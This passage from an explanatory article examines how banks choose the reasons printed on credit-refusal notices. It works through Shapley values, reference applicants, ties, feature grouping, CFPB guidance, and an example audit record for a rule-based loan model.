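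| Factor | Applicant with a 29.4% chance of default | Applicant with an 85.8% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Past-due accounts | 0% | 75.7% |
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Use of available credit | 0.5% | −0.3% |

The first applicant's notice would therefore list the age of the credit history and the number of inquiries, in that order. But this applicant's score was 3.24 above the reference applicant's and only 0.22 above the cutoff, so about 93% of the difference would also separate the reference applicant from someone barely approved. The three inquiries in the past year contributed 1.01. If each counted about equally, one fewer might have been enough for approval, whereas an applicant can only wait for a credit history to get older.

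Nair and colleagues doubt that models like the loan rules can give applicants any good reasons. The predicted risk in such a model jumps at a threshold, so two nearly identical people can get very different scores, and they see no way to justify this to the person refused. This seems to be more an objection to the policy than to the explanation. An applicant who earns 29,900 may think a limit of 30,000 is unfair, but the limit is easy to state and check.

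### What the rules support

Shanklin and colleagues examine which of the procedure's choices the law and the purpose of the notices can justify. They find that the best-supported choice is a reference applicant close to the standard for approval. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and it should show applicants where they fell short. One of the two example methods in the CFPB's comments also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The procedure allows such a reference, although Nair and colleagues' example doesn't use one.

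The legal support is weaker than this suggests, because the CFPB's other example compares the applicant with the average for *all* applicants. The law therefore permits a reference near the passing score but doesn't require one. Nair and colleagues also note that if the reference is the nearest point at which the model would approve, it differs between applicants, which may be hard to explain to customers.

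Nor does "close to approval" identify a single reference. With the decision itself as the score, the contributions for applicant 1, who has all three problems, are:

| Approved reference applicant | Debt ratio | Missed payment | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three problems | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Only a high debt ratio | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Missed payment and low income | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two people would each be refused if they had one more problem, but they lead to notices that share no reasons. Each notice lists one of applicant 1's two change sets.

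In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) found the same problem in a larger simulation. (Sudjianto also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure.) One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. The delinquency contributed most when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had just passed, but credit card borrowing contributed most when the comparison was with people who had just passed and had more similar delinquency histories, who used 27% of their credit on average.

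### Joint effects, groups and the number of reasons

Shanklin and colleagues find no clear answer on how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only in combination, while past-due accounts add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice with two reasons would list the past-due accounts and the inquiries. Correcting either factor in the pair would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

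Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would work in this example but fail for applicant 1, whose missed payment and low income would both score zero. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a bank that ranks factors by Shapley values still has to justify the way those values divide joint effects. In their example, a notice with room for four reasons would avoid the problem by listing every factor.

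Shanklin and colleagues show that, for notices of a fixed length, the procedure picks the one whose factors have the highest average contribution. The number of reasons has to be chosen separately, because the shortest notice would always have the highest average or tie for it, even if it left out a principal reason. For applicant 1, using the reference applicant with no problems, the average is 2/3 for a notice with one reason, 5/12 for the best notice with two, and 1/3 for a notice with three.

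Grouping features also changes the result. If the bank treated applicant 1's missed payment and low income as a single factor, that factor would get 1/2 and tie with the debt ratio, although the two features get only 1/3 in total when scored separately. Grouping is sensible for features that a bank can't realistically change one at a time, such as a card's balance and the share of its limit in use. But Sudjianto and Burakov warn that a high score for a group doesn't show which feature to name. A large contribution from card borrowing could reflect a high balance or a low limit.

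### Applicant 1's notice

Suppose the bank has room for two reasons. If all combinations of the three problems are equally common, the methods would print the following:

| Method | Reasons for applicant 1 |
|---|---|
| Quoting the fired rule | debt ratio, income |
| RuleFit importances | debt ratio, income |
| Shapley values, averaged over all combinations | debt ratio, then a tie |
| Wells Fargo procedure, reference with no problems | debt ratio, then a tie |
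| Share of sufficient sets (FFA) | debt ratio, then a tie |
| Anchors | debt ratio, plus either income or missed payment |
| Changing one feature at a time | debt ratio only |

The missed payment and the low income are tied. Unless the bank has a rule for ties, the software might use whichever column comes first in its data. Shanklin and colleagues' analysis leaves the ties in place. They rewrite the procedure's ranking as a correlation between how far the score falls when a group of factors changes to the reference values and what share of the notice's reasons that group includes. For applicant 1, the correlation is 0.61 for both "debt ratio, income" and "debt ratio, missed payment", and zero for a notice that names only the missed payment and the income.

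The CFPB's example methods need a score for each factor, but the loan rules don't assign scores. The bank could build a scorecard that gives 2 points for a debt ratio of 40% or less, 1 for no missed payment and 1 for an income of at least 30,000, and approve anyone with at least 2 points. The scorecard would give everyone the same decision as the rules. Applicant 1 scores 1 point below average on the debt ratio and half a point below on each of the other two factors, whether the average covers everyone or only people with exactly 2 points.

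But a scorecard with 3, 2 and 2 points and a passing score of 3 also leaves everyone's decision unchanged. The only people who score exactly 3 have a missed payment and a low income, so applicant 1 falls short of them only on the debt ratio, and the reasons given for the refusal change even though the decision doesn't.

"Debt ratio, income" correctly states what was enough for the refusal, but it could easily mislead applicant 1. Suppose applicant 1 finds a job that pays 32,000, takes on a car loan that keeps the debt ratio above 40%, and applies again within the year. Rule 2 fires, and the new notice lists the debt ratio and the missed payment as reasons. The missed payment was not in the first notice, so if it was a mistake in the credit records, the applicant has lost months in which to correct it.

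Applicant 2 would get exactly the same first notice, although in that case a higher income alone would have been enough.

### Describing the decision or advising the applicant

Shanklin and colleagues trace these difficulties to the notices' different purposes. Congress wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the real basis of their decisions. It also wanted to help applicants correct errors and learn how to improve their applications.

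The most useful advice for applicant 1 is to lower the debt ratio, since that alone leads to approval and a missed payment can't be undone. But a notice that listed only the debt ratio would be a poor safeguard against discrimination. If C meant "is a woman" instead of "has a low income", the debt ratio would still be the only feature that could reverse the decision alone for a woman in applicant 1's position. The notice would therefore omit her sex, even though the bank's rules penalized women.

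Naming all three features avoids this, and three is within the CFPB's suggested limit of four. However, the law requires the reasons to be factors "actually considered", and the loan tree never uses applicant 1's payment record. The CFPB's comment on lenders that use both a credit score and human judgment also ties the reasons to the part of the process that the applicant failed. A strict reading might therefore favor the fired rule, even though the bank could change the reasons by reordering its tests.

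The bank could keep the legal reasons separate from the advice. Below the reasons, applicant 1's notice might add: "A debt ratio of 40% or less would have led to approval. A higher income alone would not have, because you missed a payment last year." The CFPB's comments on these notices don't forbid this. The bank should make clear that the advice describes only this decision, since its rules or the applicant's circumstances may change before the next application.

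### What others need in order to check the reasons

A notice is too short to show how the bank chose the reasons, so the bank needs a separate record for auditors. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting feature importances. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Their checklist lists five choices that determine the importance scores. Three matter for the methods used on rules: what it means for a feature to be unknown, what the case is compared with, and how the method generates altered cases. The other two, the path along which a method adds up small changes and the quantity it passes back through a neural network, don't arise for the loan rules.

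The record should also state which output the importances explain. Sudjianto and Burakov distinguish a reason for refusal from evidence about default. For example, learning about an applicant's card borrowing might raise the estimated chance of default from 10% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by 2.25. They count this increase as evidence about default, given everything else in the record, but not as a reason for refusal.

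For a rule-based model, the bank should add how it handled ties and redundant conditions, and what happened when it changed the inputs. Applicant 1's record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output explained | the decision: 1 for a refusal, 0 for an approval |
| Model | Rules 1 and 2 and the default rule, in the version used that day |
| Value function | unknown features take the values of one reference applicant |
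| Reference or background data | an approved applicant with none of the three problems |
| Grouping | none |
| Importances | debt ratio 2/3, missed payment 1/6, low income 1/6 |
| Redundant conditions | "not C" in Rule 2; no effect, since the importances use only the decisions |
| Ties | missed payment and low income; the notice names both |
| Number of reasons | every relevant feature, up to four |
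| Altered cases | all eight combinations of the three features |
| Single changes | approval with a lower debt ratio; refusal with a clean payment record or a higher income |
| Joint changes | approval with a clean payment record and a higher income |
| Sufficient sets | debt ratio and missed payment; debt ratio and low income |
| Other references tried | only a high debt ratio: 0, 1/2, 1/2; missed payment and low income: 1, 0, 0 |

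An auditor who can run the model but not read its rules could reproduce all the importances and checks from the eight decisions, but would need the rules to confirm the redundant condition.
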